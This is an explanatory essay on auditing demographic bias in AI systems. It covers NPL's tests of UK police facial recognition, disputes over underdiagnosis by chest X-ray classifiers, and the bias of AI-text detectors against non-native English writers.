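The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the NEC software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. It recruited 405 people, mainly through agencies that supply extras, with police cadets to cover the under-18s (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). The recruits walked past police cameras about 4,000 times in total during five live deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022.

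The researchers later replayed the video against 178,000 custody photographs, split about equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. They ignored matches for members of the public, because nobody could tell which were correct. The table shows how many participants had at least one false match.

| Threshold | FPIR | Asian (of 98) | Black (of 111) | White (of 170) | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
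| 0.64 | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.58 | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.56 | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 | 16 | 17 |

At a threshold of 0.56, a fifth of the Black participants had a false match, compared with 2% of the white participants. At 0.64 nobody did, with the same people, video and software. Every group has a range of similarity scores when its members are compared with other people, and the range for Black participants reached higher. A threshold above all the ranges produces no false matches and therefore no gap between groups. As the threshold falls, false matches appear first in the group whose scores reach highest.

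Mansfield found a statistically significant imbalance at the lowest threshold but none at 0.60, the software's default setting. Under NPL's criteria, a system is equitable if the groups' results are identical, or if the difference between them is not statistically significant or is too small to matter in use. Mansfield therefore called the system equitable at 0.60 and above.

A small test can pass the significance criterion more easily, because a test with few errors can rarely show a significant difference. At 0.60 only six people had false matches, and none of them was white. An exact test comparing the Asian and Black participants with the white ones gives a p-value of about 0.035, below the usual limit of 0.05. Choosing that comparison after seeing the counts overstates the evidence, but six errors can't show that the groups are treated equally. Even if none of 111 Black participants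 has a false match, the true share could be as high as 2.7% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The same problem affects missed matches. At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and everyone else on 90%. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and Mansfield classed the system as equitable on this measure too.

Participants under 21 had a significantly lower recognition rate than older ones, 84% against 90%, but age was confounded with crowding. Most of the under-21s were cadets who attended on 16 July, when the street was most crowded. On that day the software recognised 77% of participants shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones, presumably because taller people blocked the camera's view of shorter ones. Mansfield attributed the lower rate among under-21s to a combination of age, height and crowding. An auditor with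 only the age figures might have blamed the way the software handles young faces.

The police use much smaller watchlists than the one in the test. For a watchlist of 10,000 reference images, Mansfield divided the observed rate by 17.8 and estimated about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by at the default threshold. Between 24,000 and 38,000 people a day passed the cameras in the London deployments, which would mean four to six false alerts a day.

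The make-up of the watchlist can reverse the gap. Using still photographs of the participants, Mansfield estimated false positive rates for two imaginary watchlists with demographics based on local arrests. With 10,000 London references and a threshold of 0.56, the rate was 1 in 920 for Black women and 1 in 5,800 for white men. With 1,000 South Wales references and the same threshold, white men had the highest rate, 1 in 32,000, while the rate for Black women was below 1 in 100,000. The figure for white men comes from false matches for a single man, so the South Wales ranking is fragile, but it illustrates how audits of the same software at two police forces could reach opposite conclusions.

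### The test of the Police National Database algorithm

The 2023 study also covered retrospective searches. A police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, reported "no demographic performance variation" for them. That result concerns only correct matches. The researchers set no threshold, and the right person came first on the list in every search. False matches did vary between groups. Of the 17 participants whose photographs scored at least 0.56 against a stranger, 11 were Black, 4 were Asian and 2 were white.

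Different software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, searches the Police National Database, which holds custody photographs from forces across the country. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the software's test results. The researchers reused photographs of 401 people from the 2022 study, including 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 82 white women and 86 white men. The probes were custody-style portraits, phone pictures, ordinary camera pictures and selfies. The researchers ran 3,914 searches for people absent from a reference database of about 180,000 images, which again had equal numbers from each group.

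The next table gives each group's false positive identification rate in percent. The last column gives the true positive rate, the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person among the top two candidates and above the threshold.

| Threshold | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men | Everyone | True positive rate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
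| 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.9 |
| 0.85 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 97.4 |
| 0.80 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 99.0 |
| 0.75 | 20.9 | 15.8 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 13.1 | 99.5 |
| 0.70 | 48.0 | 38.6 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 32.6 | 99.8 |

Press reports have cited a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women, which applies at a threshold of 0.80. At 0.90 the rate is zero, and at 0.70 it is 71.6%. NPL used 0.80 for its significance tests because it wanted a threshold that was within the range police use and that made differences visible. The 9.9% figure is also imprecise because it rests on repeated pictures of only 60 women. Its standard error of 2.6 points implies a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 15%.

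At a threshold of 0.85, NPL judged the differences too small to test for significance. The percentages imply about nine false positives in total, roughly seven of them in searches for Black women. Few errors of any kind occurred at this threshold, but the pattern matches the one at lower thresholds, where there is plenty of evidence.

Reporting results only by ethnicity would have hidden much of this. At 0.80, the rate for all Black participants was 5.5%, which averaged very different rates for women and men.

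Whether a higher threshold makes the software fairer depends on whether one compares the groups by difference or by ratio. When the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.75, the difference between Black women and white men falls from 63 percentage points to 37, but the ratio rises from about 9 to 24. NPL noted the same pattern in the lists of candidates, where a stricter threshold made false matches rarer for every group but increased the relative imbalance between them.

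A strict threshold also produces a gap in missed matches. At 0.90, where no group had any false positives, the software found 97.9% of Asian participants, 91.3% of white participants and 86.9% of Black participants, and the differences were statistically significant. At 0.80, all three figures were about 99%. A police force that moved from 0.80 to 0.90 would therefore remove the gap in false positives but introduce one in missed suspects.

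### Who ends up on the list

In live recognition, a false match affects the passer-by whose face was the probe. In a retrospective search, it affects someone in the database, who may become a suspect because a stranger looks similar. The table groups searches by the person in the probe, so its rates do not directly measure the risk to people in the database.

NPL therefore also counted how often each group appeared as the top false candidate. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of probes from each group, 37% of these candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. The researchers then reweighted the probes to match police arrest figures, in which white men are far more numerous. The share of Black women fell to 9%, and that of white men rose to 29%. The share of searches returning any false candidate also fell, from 34% to 13%. NPL concluded that the mix of probes can affect fairness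 more than the algorithm's bias does.

This is correct for the number of wrong candidates, but it leaves a disparity. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests in those figures and 9% of the false candidates, while white men account for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false candidates. Each group had about the same number of pictures in the test database, so a white man in it was more likely than a Black woman to be wrongly returned. This is because the police would search for many more white men, but a Black woman's risk was high relative to the number of searches for Black women.

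### Test photographs and police photographs

The participants' photographs were much better than many that the police search with. If a picture was out of focus or the person's eyes were shut, the photographer generally took another. In the database test, the faces measured about 200 pixels between the eyes. The participants had also posed for their reference pictures within a day or two of their probe pictures, so the tests could not measure the effect of ageing. Mansfield defended retaking poor pictures, saying that the images needed to be consistent across groups. That makes sense for testing whether the algorithm itself treats groups differently, but it removes a possible cause of unequal errors in use. He acknowledged that performance might be worse with low-quality or low-resolution images.

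Poor-quality probe images can cause both missed matches and false matches. When Mansfield's team relaxed the settings for detecting faces in the street video, the software recognised 89% of the people it should have, up from 85%. The false positive rate also rose, from 0.25% to 0.30%, because some of the extra faces were of poorer quality and more likely to match a stranger. NPL's report on the database algorithm says that scores change with image quality and that the police may need to adjust the threshold. If an operator lowers it to recover matches lost to a blurred picture, the difference between groups becomes larger, as the table shows.

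Poor images could also be more common for one group than another. The NPL tests were designed to exclude this source of confounding. In the NIST tests, the groups with the most missed matches differed between mugshots and border photographs, but the gap in false positives persisted even in high-quality portraits. So better probes would probably reduce some gaps in missed matches without removing the gap in false positives. NPL's results at 0.80, which came from good photographs, also suggest this.

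The laboratory rates also can't be applied directly to police searches because the police database is much larger. According to POST, the Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, roughly 90 times as many as in the test, so the false positive rates at any given threshold should be higher in use than in the laboratory. Multiplying the laboratory rates by 90 would not give a reliable estimate, because this works only for small rates and because errors are concentrated in certain people. In the 2023 study, for example, one participant's photographs scored above 0.60 against five different strangers.

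The rates would not rise equally, either. Suppose the national database had the same make-up as the arrest figures. A search for a Black woman would then involve five or six times as many pictures of Black women as in the test, while a search for a white man would involve nearly 400 times as many pictures of white men. The gap between the two groups' false positive rates could shrink or reverse. The test results cannot be used to determine which, because the test produced no measurable false positive rate for white men at the stricter thresholds.

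In 2023–24 Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the national database, and 57 (1.5%) produced a positive match or lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. In the laboratory, the Cognitec software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The two rates aren't directly comparable because every laboratory search was for someone whose picture was in the database, whereas many Scottish suspects may never have been photographed in custody. Poor probe images, the threshold or an operator's rejection of candidates could also explain the low Scottish figure, and the totals don't separate these causes.

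### Replies and the missing operational data

The Home Office has said that it wants to remove bias from these algorithms entirely, and that police training and procedures protect the public in the meantime. Neither NPL test shows whether they do, because the researchers left out the human check of candidates. An operator might reject most false matches, or might find them convincing because the software picked the most similar faces from a huge collection.

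Wilding and Boffey reported that some police forces complained when a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use a version they knew was biased (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). Fewer candidates can mean fewer false matches, fewer correct ones or both, so the number of candidates alone could not justify either version.

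The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only shortly before it responded in December 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

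Cognitec's reply resembles Amazon's defence of its gender classifier. Cognitec told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that upgrades since version 5.5 had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. That may be a good reason to upgrade to the current version, 5.9, but NPL tested 5.5 because the police were using it.

The Home Office plans to use software from another company, Idemia, in a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested this software on the same 2022 dataset, and the National Physical Laboratory (2026) used the dataset again to test a live system from Corsight. Reusing the photographs prevents a change of test data from being mistaken for an improvement in the software. It also means that no product is tested on blurred, distant or old pictures, which the dataset lacks.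 Auditors also cannot compare the products at the same nominal threshold, because each algorithm has its own scale of scores.

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the technology. The inspectors' findings were published by November 2026, and CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a seller of face-matching software, links them to 291,341 police searches. If all of those searches had been for people absent from the database, a false positive rate of 0.2% would have returned the wrong person in about 580 of them. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

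To measure the deployment gap, the watchdog or another auditor would need a sample of real searches, including those that returned no candidates. For each search, the police would have to supply the probe image, the threshold, the candidates with their scores, the operator's decision, and the demographic group of each person where known. The auditor would also need to know who the probe image shows. Investigations seldom establish that for every search, and the solved cases may have clearer pictures than the rest.

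Researchers could fill part of the gap by photographing volunteers with ordinary CCTV and searching the national database for them at the threshold the police use, with and without the volunteers' own pictures in the database. Mansfield suggested the cheaper first step of degrading the existing test photographs in a controlled way and running the searches again. That would show how error rates change with blur or low resolution in each group, but the auditor would still need police records to find out how common such pictures are.

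## Chest X-ray classifiers and the dispute over underdiagnosis

The organisers of the British face tests knew who was in every photograph, so they could tell a correct match from a false one. Auditors of chest X-ray classifiers rarely know for certain which patients are ill, because their labels usually come from a radiologist's written report, and the radiologist may have missed something. If doctors miss illness more often in some groups than in others, the labels contain the same bias the auditor is looking for.

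The classifiers in this dispute are research models that academic teams trained on public data. The teams wanted to study a kind of tool that developers have proposed for clinics, especially for triage (deciding which patients a doctor should see first). The measured gaps are therefore predictions about how such a tool might perform if deployed.

### The 2021 study

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the same type of neural network on each of three American collections of X-rays and on all three combined.

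| Collection | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 |
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |

Each image has labels for more than a dozen conditions, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Another label, "no finding", applies when none of the conditions is positive. Software extracted these labels from the radiologists' reports.

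For the label "no finding", a positive result means the patient appears healthy. A false positive is therefore an ill patient whom the classifier marks as healthy and who would go to the back of the queue in triage. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues called the false positive rate for this label the underdiagnosis rate. The opposite error, marking a healthy patient as ill, is overdiagnosis.

The team split each collection at random into training, validation and test sets, keeping all of a patient's images in the same set, and applied the same threshold to every patient. In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and those with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. For example, the classifier missed illness more often in Hispanic women than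 in white women.

Women and younger patients also had the highest underdiagnosis rates in CheXpert and in the combined collection. In ChestX-ray14, however, the highest rates were for men and for patients over 80. The team suggested several possible reasons: the test set included few people over 80, a different program had produced the labels, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with an illness that its doctors are studying. Admitting only these patients is a form of selection that could change which ill patients appear in each age group.

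Selection also affects the results by race and insurance. Of the datasets in the 2021 study, only MIMIC-CXR included this information, and the hospital had collected it only for patients admitted to intensive care. The comparison therefore excluded about 100,000 X-rays of people who went no further than the emergency department. Triage would probably take place in the emergency department, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

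The choice of metric reversed some of the results. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated the false discovery rate, which here is the share of patients marked healthy who were ill. By that measure, the classifier did better for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones. A smaller share of the younger patients were ill, so a "healthy" result was more often right for them.

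### Two objections in *Nature Medicine*

The journal that published the study printed two critical letters in 2022. One of them, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022), argued that at least three differences between the groups could have produced the gaps. The groups differ in age and other characteristics (population shift) and in how common each disease is (prevalence shift), and doctors may have diagnosed them by different standards (annotation shift).

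In CheXpert, the share of X-rays labeled "no finding" varies a good deal by age and race. Among women over 40, it is 7% for white patients and 9% for Black patients. Among women under 40, it is 15% and 21%. Bernhardt and colleagues wrote that one should expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates when prevalence differs this much between groups.

A difference in prevalence can change a false positive rate through training, though it does not do so by itself. Neural networks can infer age, sex and race from a chest X-ray. If "no finding" is more common in one group, a network that learns this will give that group higher scores for "no finding" when the visible signs are the same. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is healthy equal the odds for the patient's group multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the image. The group odds are 0.21/0.79, or 0.27, for Black women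 under 40 and 0.07/0.93, or 0.075, for white women over 40.

Suppose the classifier marks a patient healthy when the probability of health reaches 20%, or odds of 0.25. An older white woman is marked healthy only if her image multiplies her odds of health by at least 3.3. For a younger Black woman the factor need only be 0.94, so she can be marked healthy even if her image is slight evidence of illness. The classifier will therefore miss more of the ill patients in the younger group, even though it uses accurate statistics sensibly.

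The main point of the second letter, by Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), is in its title, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms*. Age is an obvious possible confounder, and the 2021 study had already excluded patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, because age confounded their results.

Differences in the mix of diseases may also help explain the gap. In the 2021 study, patients whose illness the classifier missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion, so some diseases were evidently harder to detect. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for MIMIC-CXR which imply that effusion appears in 38% of white patients' abnormal X-rays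 but only 27% of Black patients'. If effusions are easier to detect than most other conditions, this difference alone would raise the underdiagnosis rate for Black patients.

The most serious objection in Bernhardt and colleagues' letter was to the random split of the data into training and test sets, which gives both sets the same kinds of labelling errors. A model that has learned to repeat those errors will match the test labels and may show no gap, while a model that diagnoses everyone correctly will differ from the labels for the group that doctors underdiagnosed. Interpreting the gaps as underdiagnosis by the algorithm requires assuming that the test labels are largely correct. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would also be largely correct, and the model would have had no biased labels to learn from. The letter disputed this interpretation of the gaps but did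 not claim that the models were fair.

### The case for the original finding

The original authors replied to both letters in the same journal that year. Their 2021 paper had already made arguments relevant to the dispute, and some of them are still convincing.

The most important point is that a missed illness harms the patient whatever caused the error. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues wrote that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even where prevalence differs, because a group whose illnesses the classifier misses more often is at a disadvantage either way. The random split supports their argument because it gives the test set the same mix of patients as the hospital. If the labels are right, the crude gap is a reasonable estimate of the gap in deployment at that hospital. Adjusting for age would answer a different question, about what causes the gap. Bernhardt and colleagues anticipated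 this argument and replied that the labels may be wrong, in which case even the size of the gap is uncertain.

The team also found that groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, so the classifier was leaning towards "healthy" for them. If it had simply been less accurate for those groups, it would have made more errors of both kinds. This rules out random noise as the main explanation, but it doesn't identify the cause, because anything that raises a group's scores relative to a common threshold produces the same pattern, including the differences in prevalence described above.

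Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledged that clinical records are a biased standard for labels, but argued that this makes the finding more worrying. Earlier research had found that doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups, so a classifier that also misses patients whom doctors did diagnose adds to the existing bias.

They had also considered giving each group its own threshold, which Bernhardt and colleagues list among the possible corrections for population and prevalence shift. This requires knowing each patient's group, and race has no sharp boundaries. Combining race with age, sex and insurance multiplies the number of thresholds, and some of the resulting groups are too small for a reliable estimate. Equalising underdiagnosis alone is easy, but it can create a large gap in overdiagnosis.

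### Balancing the test set and swapping the training data

Glocker and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the first letter, tested how much of the gap depended on the mix of patients. They trained a network of the same type on parts of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and set one threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% over all patients. They then built new test sets by drawing scans at random from the original set, with some drawn several times and others not at all. This resampling balanced the numbers of white, Asian and Black patients and controlled for differences in age and disease prevalence.

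They also tested the CheXpert-trained model on MIMIC-CXR and the MIMIC-CXR-trained model on CheXpert. The table gives each result in percent, for Black patients first and white patients second.

| Test data and measure | Original test set | Resampled test set | Original test set, model from the other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, false positive rate for "no finding" | 23 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 23 / 20 |
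| MIMIC-CXR, false positive rate for "no finding" | 25 / 19 | 21 / 20 | 25 / 19 |
| CheXpert, true positive rate for pleural effusion | 71 / 77 | 72 / 78 | 69 / 74 |
| MIMIC-CXR, true positive rate for pleural effusion | 79 / 84 | 80 / 85 | 75 / 82 |

For "no finding", resampling removed the 3-point gap on CheXpert and cut the gap on MIMIC-CXR from 6 points to 1. Age differences probably account for much of this. Black patients were on average younger than white patients, by 8 years in CheXpert and 5 years in MIMIC-CXR, and younger patients had higher underdiagnosis rates in the 2021 study. Matching the share of "no finding" cases could not have narrowed the gap by itself, because the underdiagnosis rate includes only ill patients. A change in the mix of diseases among those patients could have contributed.

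Even before resampling, the models distinguished ill patients from healthy ones about equally well in both groups. On the original MIMIC-CXR test set, Youden's J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) for "no finding" was 0.55 for both Black and white patients. But the classifier marked ill patients as healthy more often, and healthy patients as ill less often, when the patients were Black. These errors have different consequences, so an equal J does not offset the harm to ill patients marked as healthy.

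The deployment gap also remains. In a hospital with MIMIC-CXR's patients, this model would mark as healthy about 250 of every 1,000 X-rays from ill Black patients and 190 of every 1,000 from ill white patients. Even if the difference in age explains most of that gap, the model's weakness with younger patients is one of its causes, just as the passport checker's weakness with poor photographs contributed to the gap in that example.

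Pleural effusion gave a different result. Here a positive label means illness, so the share of ill patients the model misses is one minus the true positive rate. On CheXpert the model missed 29% of effusions in Black patients and 23% in white patients. After resampling it missed 28% and 22%, so the gap was still 6 points. Differences in age and prevalence, at least as the resampling controlled for them, do not explain the gap.

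Glocker and colleagues concluded that the models were worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The evidence comes mainly from CheXpert, where J after resampling was 0.54 for Black patients and 0.57 for white patients. On MIMIC-CXR, J was 0.64 and 0.63 respectively, which suggests that a common threshold suited the two groups differently in that dataset. Either way, more Black patients with an effusion would go undetected at the threshold the researchers used.

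Resampling makes the adjusted figures look more certain than they are. The original CheXpert test set has only 312 "no finding" scans from Black patients. Resampling only copied existing scans, yet it narrowed the 95% confidence interval for these patients' true positive rate from 8 points wide to 2. Balancing a test set for one comparison can also distort another. When the races were balanced on CheXpert, the true positive rate for "no finding" went from 79% for both sexes to 78% for women and 82% for men.

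In the swapped test, the gaps for "no finding" were the same whichever hospital had supplied the training data, even though the two datasets differ. "No finding" applies to 9% of the scans in CheXpert and 31% in MIMIC-CXR, and Black patients account for 7% of the scans in CheXpert and 19% in MIMIC-CXR. If a peculiarity of one training set had caused the gap, a model trained on the other should have produced a different gap. Glocker and colleagues inferred that the composition of the test sets was a more likely cause than bias in the model.

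That inference is reasonable but incomplete, because the training sets have much in common. In both, Black patients are younger and more often have the label "no finding". The same labelling program processed the reports for both. A network could therefore learn the same bias from either hospital, and swapping the data would not reveal it.

### When the labels are wrong

Resampling cannot correct wrong labels, because it changes only how often each scan counts. An ill patient whom the doctor recorded as healthy is still labeled healthy. Matching the groups on prevalence can even hide these errors. If "no finding" is more common among Black patients because doctors miss more of their illnesses, matching adjusts for those missed diagnoses as if they were a real difference in health.

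To see how such errors distort an audit, suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients in group B are ill, and that doctors recorded 100 of those 500 as "no finding". The labels for group A are all correct. The table compares three classifiers that make no mistakes in group A.

| Behaviour in group B | Ill patients it actually misses | Measured underdiagnosis rate | Measured overdiagnosis rate |
|---|---|---|---|
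| Diagnoses everyone correctly | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Repeats the doctors' errors | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeats them and misses 50 more ill patients | 30% | 12.5% | 0% |

The correct classifier appears biased because it identifies 100 ill patients among the 600 whom the doctors labelled healthy, and the audit counts each one as a false alarm. The classifier that repeats the doctors' errors gets a perfect result, although it misses a fifth of the ill patients in group B.

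The last row resembles the 2021 finding, with more underdiagnosis in the disadvantaged group and no extra overdiagnosis. Here the audit understates the harm, since the measured gap is 12.5 points and the true gap is 30. If the classifier was correct, missed diagnoses in the test labels could not have produced this pattern, which supports the original authors. But the pattern could have arisen if the labels more often marked healthy people in group B as ill, because a correct classifier would then seem to miss illnesses that those people never had.

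Both kinds of error are plausible in these collections. Bernhardt and colleagues report that the CheXpert labelling program had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding" when checked against radiologists' annotations. F1 combines the share of true cases that a program finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The 2021 team also counted a condition as absent if the report called it uncertain or did not mention it. An X-ray with possible pneumonia and nothing else could therefore receive the label "no finding".

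The quality of automatic labels can also vary between groups. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* describes a test of four labelling tools, including CheXpert's. The tools were 82.9% to 94.3% accurate overall but did poorly on reports about patients over 80. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier paper by members of the 2021 team, called such labels "silver" at best and warned that their errors could compound any bias in the model.

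In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) explain why the data alone cannot settle the dispute. Groups may differ in how often they have a disease, how it looks on a scan, or how doctors label it, and each difference can arise from biology or from unequal care. In their examples, each difference produces the same patterns in the data whether its cause is legitimate or unfair. To tell which it is, an investigator has to find out how the hospital selected, scanned and diagnosed its patients.

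Differences in appearance matter especially for the gap between women and men. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) notes that breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed in an X-ray. This could make disease harder to see in some women even with perfect labels and matched ages. Jones and colleagues point out that a gap in accuracy is a poor measure of bias in the algorithm, because a disease may not be equally detectable in every group.

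The remedies also differ. Resampling or additional data may correct for differences in prevalence, but Jones and colleagues, like Castro and colleagues, see little alternative to relabelling when labelling bias is suspected. Radiologists could relabel the X-rays without knowing the patient's race, although they would sometimes miss the same illnesses as the original radiologists. Confirmed outcomes, such as the result of a later scan or biopsy, would be better evidence, but they have the same selection problem as the biopsied moles.

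### Whether fairness carries over to another hospital

A hospital that buys a classifier also needs to know whether a small gap measured elsewhere will stay small among its own patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, investigated this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four ways of grouping patients, and several methods for reducing gaps. They then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

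Models with higher overall accuracy in Boston also tended to have higher accuracy elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of label and patient grouping, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In 3 more, the relationship was positive but weak. Correlations ranged from 0.98, for effusion and age, to −0.50, for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

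One of their examples goes in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. A model trained on CheXpert had almost equal underdiagnosis rates for women and men at Stanford, with a gap of 0.1 points. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

These gaps are crude, so they don't explain why fairness failed to carry over. The collections differ in patients, equipment and diseases. They also differ in what "no finding" means, because hospitals and labelling programs look for different conditions. The label applies to 10% of images in CheXpert and 54% in ChestX-ray14. Some of the change in the gaps could therefore come from the labels. Whatever the cause, a hospital needs results for its own patients, but according to Yang, Zhang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration did not even require developers to test clinical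 AI on outside data.

The team also looked for a way to choose a model before seeing any data from the new hospital. Models whose internal features contained the least information about age, sex or race had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than models picked for having the smallest gap in Boston. Within MIMIC-CXR, models that encoded more about age had larger gaps between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for "no finding".

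Glocker and colleagues had warned that finding information about race in a classifier's internal features does not prove that the classifier uses it to diagnose disease. They could predict race from the features of their disease model, but they could do so almost as well from those of a network trained only on everyday photographs. The correlations in the 2024 study are better evidence because they link the amount of information about race to the size of the gap, though they do not establish that one causes the other.

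A similar problem appears outside imaging. Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, studied a model that predicts which surgical patients will still be taking opioids months later. The model performed equally well across groups at Stanford, but small differences appeared on records from the Veterans Health Administration, where prolonged use was more than twice as common. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 there for Hispanic patients, compared with 0.70 for others. It scored 0.63 for patients who had taken opioids before surgery, compared with 0.68 for those who had not.

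Sample size may explain part of the change. The Stanford test had about 8,300 patients and the veterans' data had 397,150, so the larger test could detect differences the smaller one would have missed. Retraining on the veterans' data raised the overall score from 0.70 to 0.82, but a gap remained between patients with and without earlier opioid use.

Gaps in X-ray diagnosis persist in newer types of model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, which learns from X-rays paired with their written reports and needs no separate disease labels. On MIMIC-CXR, its underdiagnosis rate for "no finding" was around 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

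This study also had better labels for some of its tests, because radiologists had annotated the images. On 666 CheXpert images, the model had larger gaps between groups than three radiologists who read the same images for three conditions. This comparison partly controls for difficulty, because if one group's illnesses were simply harder to see, the radiologists' results should have shown a similar gap. But if the 666 images had the same make-up as CheXpert as a whole, only about 36 would come from Black patients, and fewer still would show any particular disease. The published p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, are far too small for a sample of this size. The study apparently treated 1,000 random resamples of the same images as independent evidence.

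Yang, Liu and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional classifier of the kind used in the 2021 study. On MIMIC-CXR, the two were about equally accurate overall, but CheXzero had smaller gaps for every patient grouping and label compared. On the four collections from other hospitals, the conventional classifier generally had smaller gaps. A hospital in Spain or Vietnam that chose between them based on the Boston results could easily have picked the less fair model for its own patients.

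## AI-text detectors and writers whose first language is not English

Wrong labels make the X-ray results hard to interpret, but they are a smaller problem for audits of AI-text detectors. These programs estimate whether a language model such as ChatGPT wrote a passage, and schools and universities use them to check students' work. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so auditors can be nearly certain that people wrote any essay from before that date. If a detector flags one of these essays as machine-written, they can count that as a false positive. Auditors have more difficulty finding essays by native and non-native speakers that differ in little besides the writers' first language.

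### From a text to a score

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Perplexity summarises how well the model predicted the whole text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σᵢ log P(wordᵢ | the words before it) ),

where N is the number of words. If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Language models favour likely words, so their own writing tends to have low perplexity. The simplest detectors flag any text below a cut-off.

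Other detectors learn from examples. Hao (2026) describes two common designs in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*. In one, developers measure features of human-written and machine-written essays, such as perplexity and grammar, and train a classifier on those features. In the other, they train a neural network on the raw text, and the network learns its own features, which are harder to inspect.

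Plain vocabulary lowers perplexity because common words are easier to predict. After "the results were very", a language model will assign "good" a higher probability than "heartening", and a writer who knows fewer English words will choose "good" more often. But Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found in *Different Time, Different Language* that grammar errors make a text less predictable, which raises its perplexity. A non-native writer's text can therefore have lower or higher perplexity than a native writer's, depending on which effect is larger.

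### The 2023 study

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors in March 2023: Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, OpenAI, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT. The non-native sample was 91 essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, all from 2020 or earlier and collected from a Chinese educational forum. The native sample was 88 essays by US eighth-graders (usually aged 13 or 14) from a public dataset for automated essay scoring.

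On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and these 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

*Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) still cites the 61% figure as evidence that detectors fail, taking it from *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026). The figure describes software that is now more than three years old.

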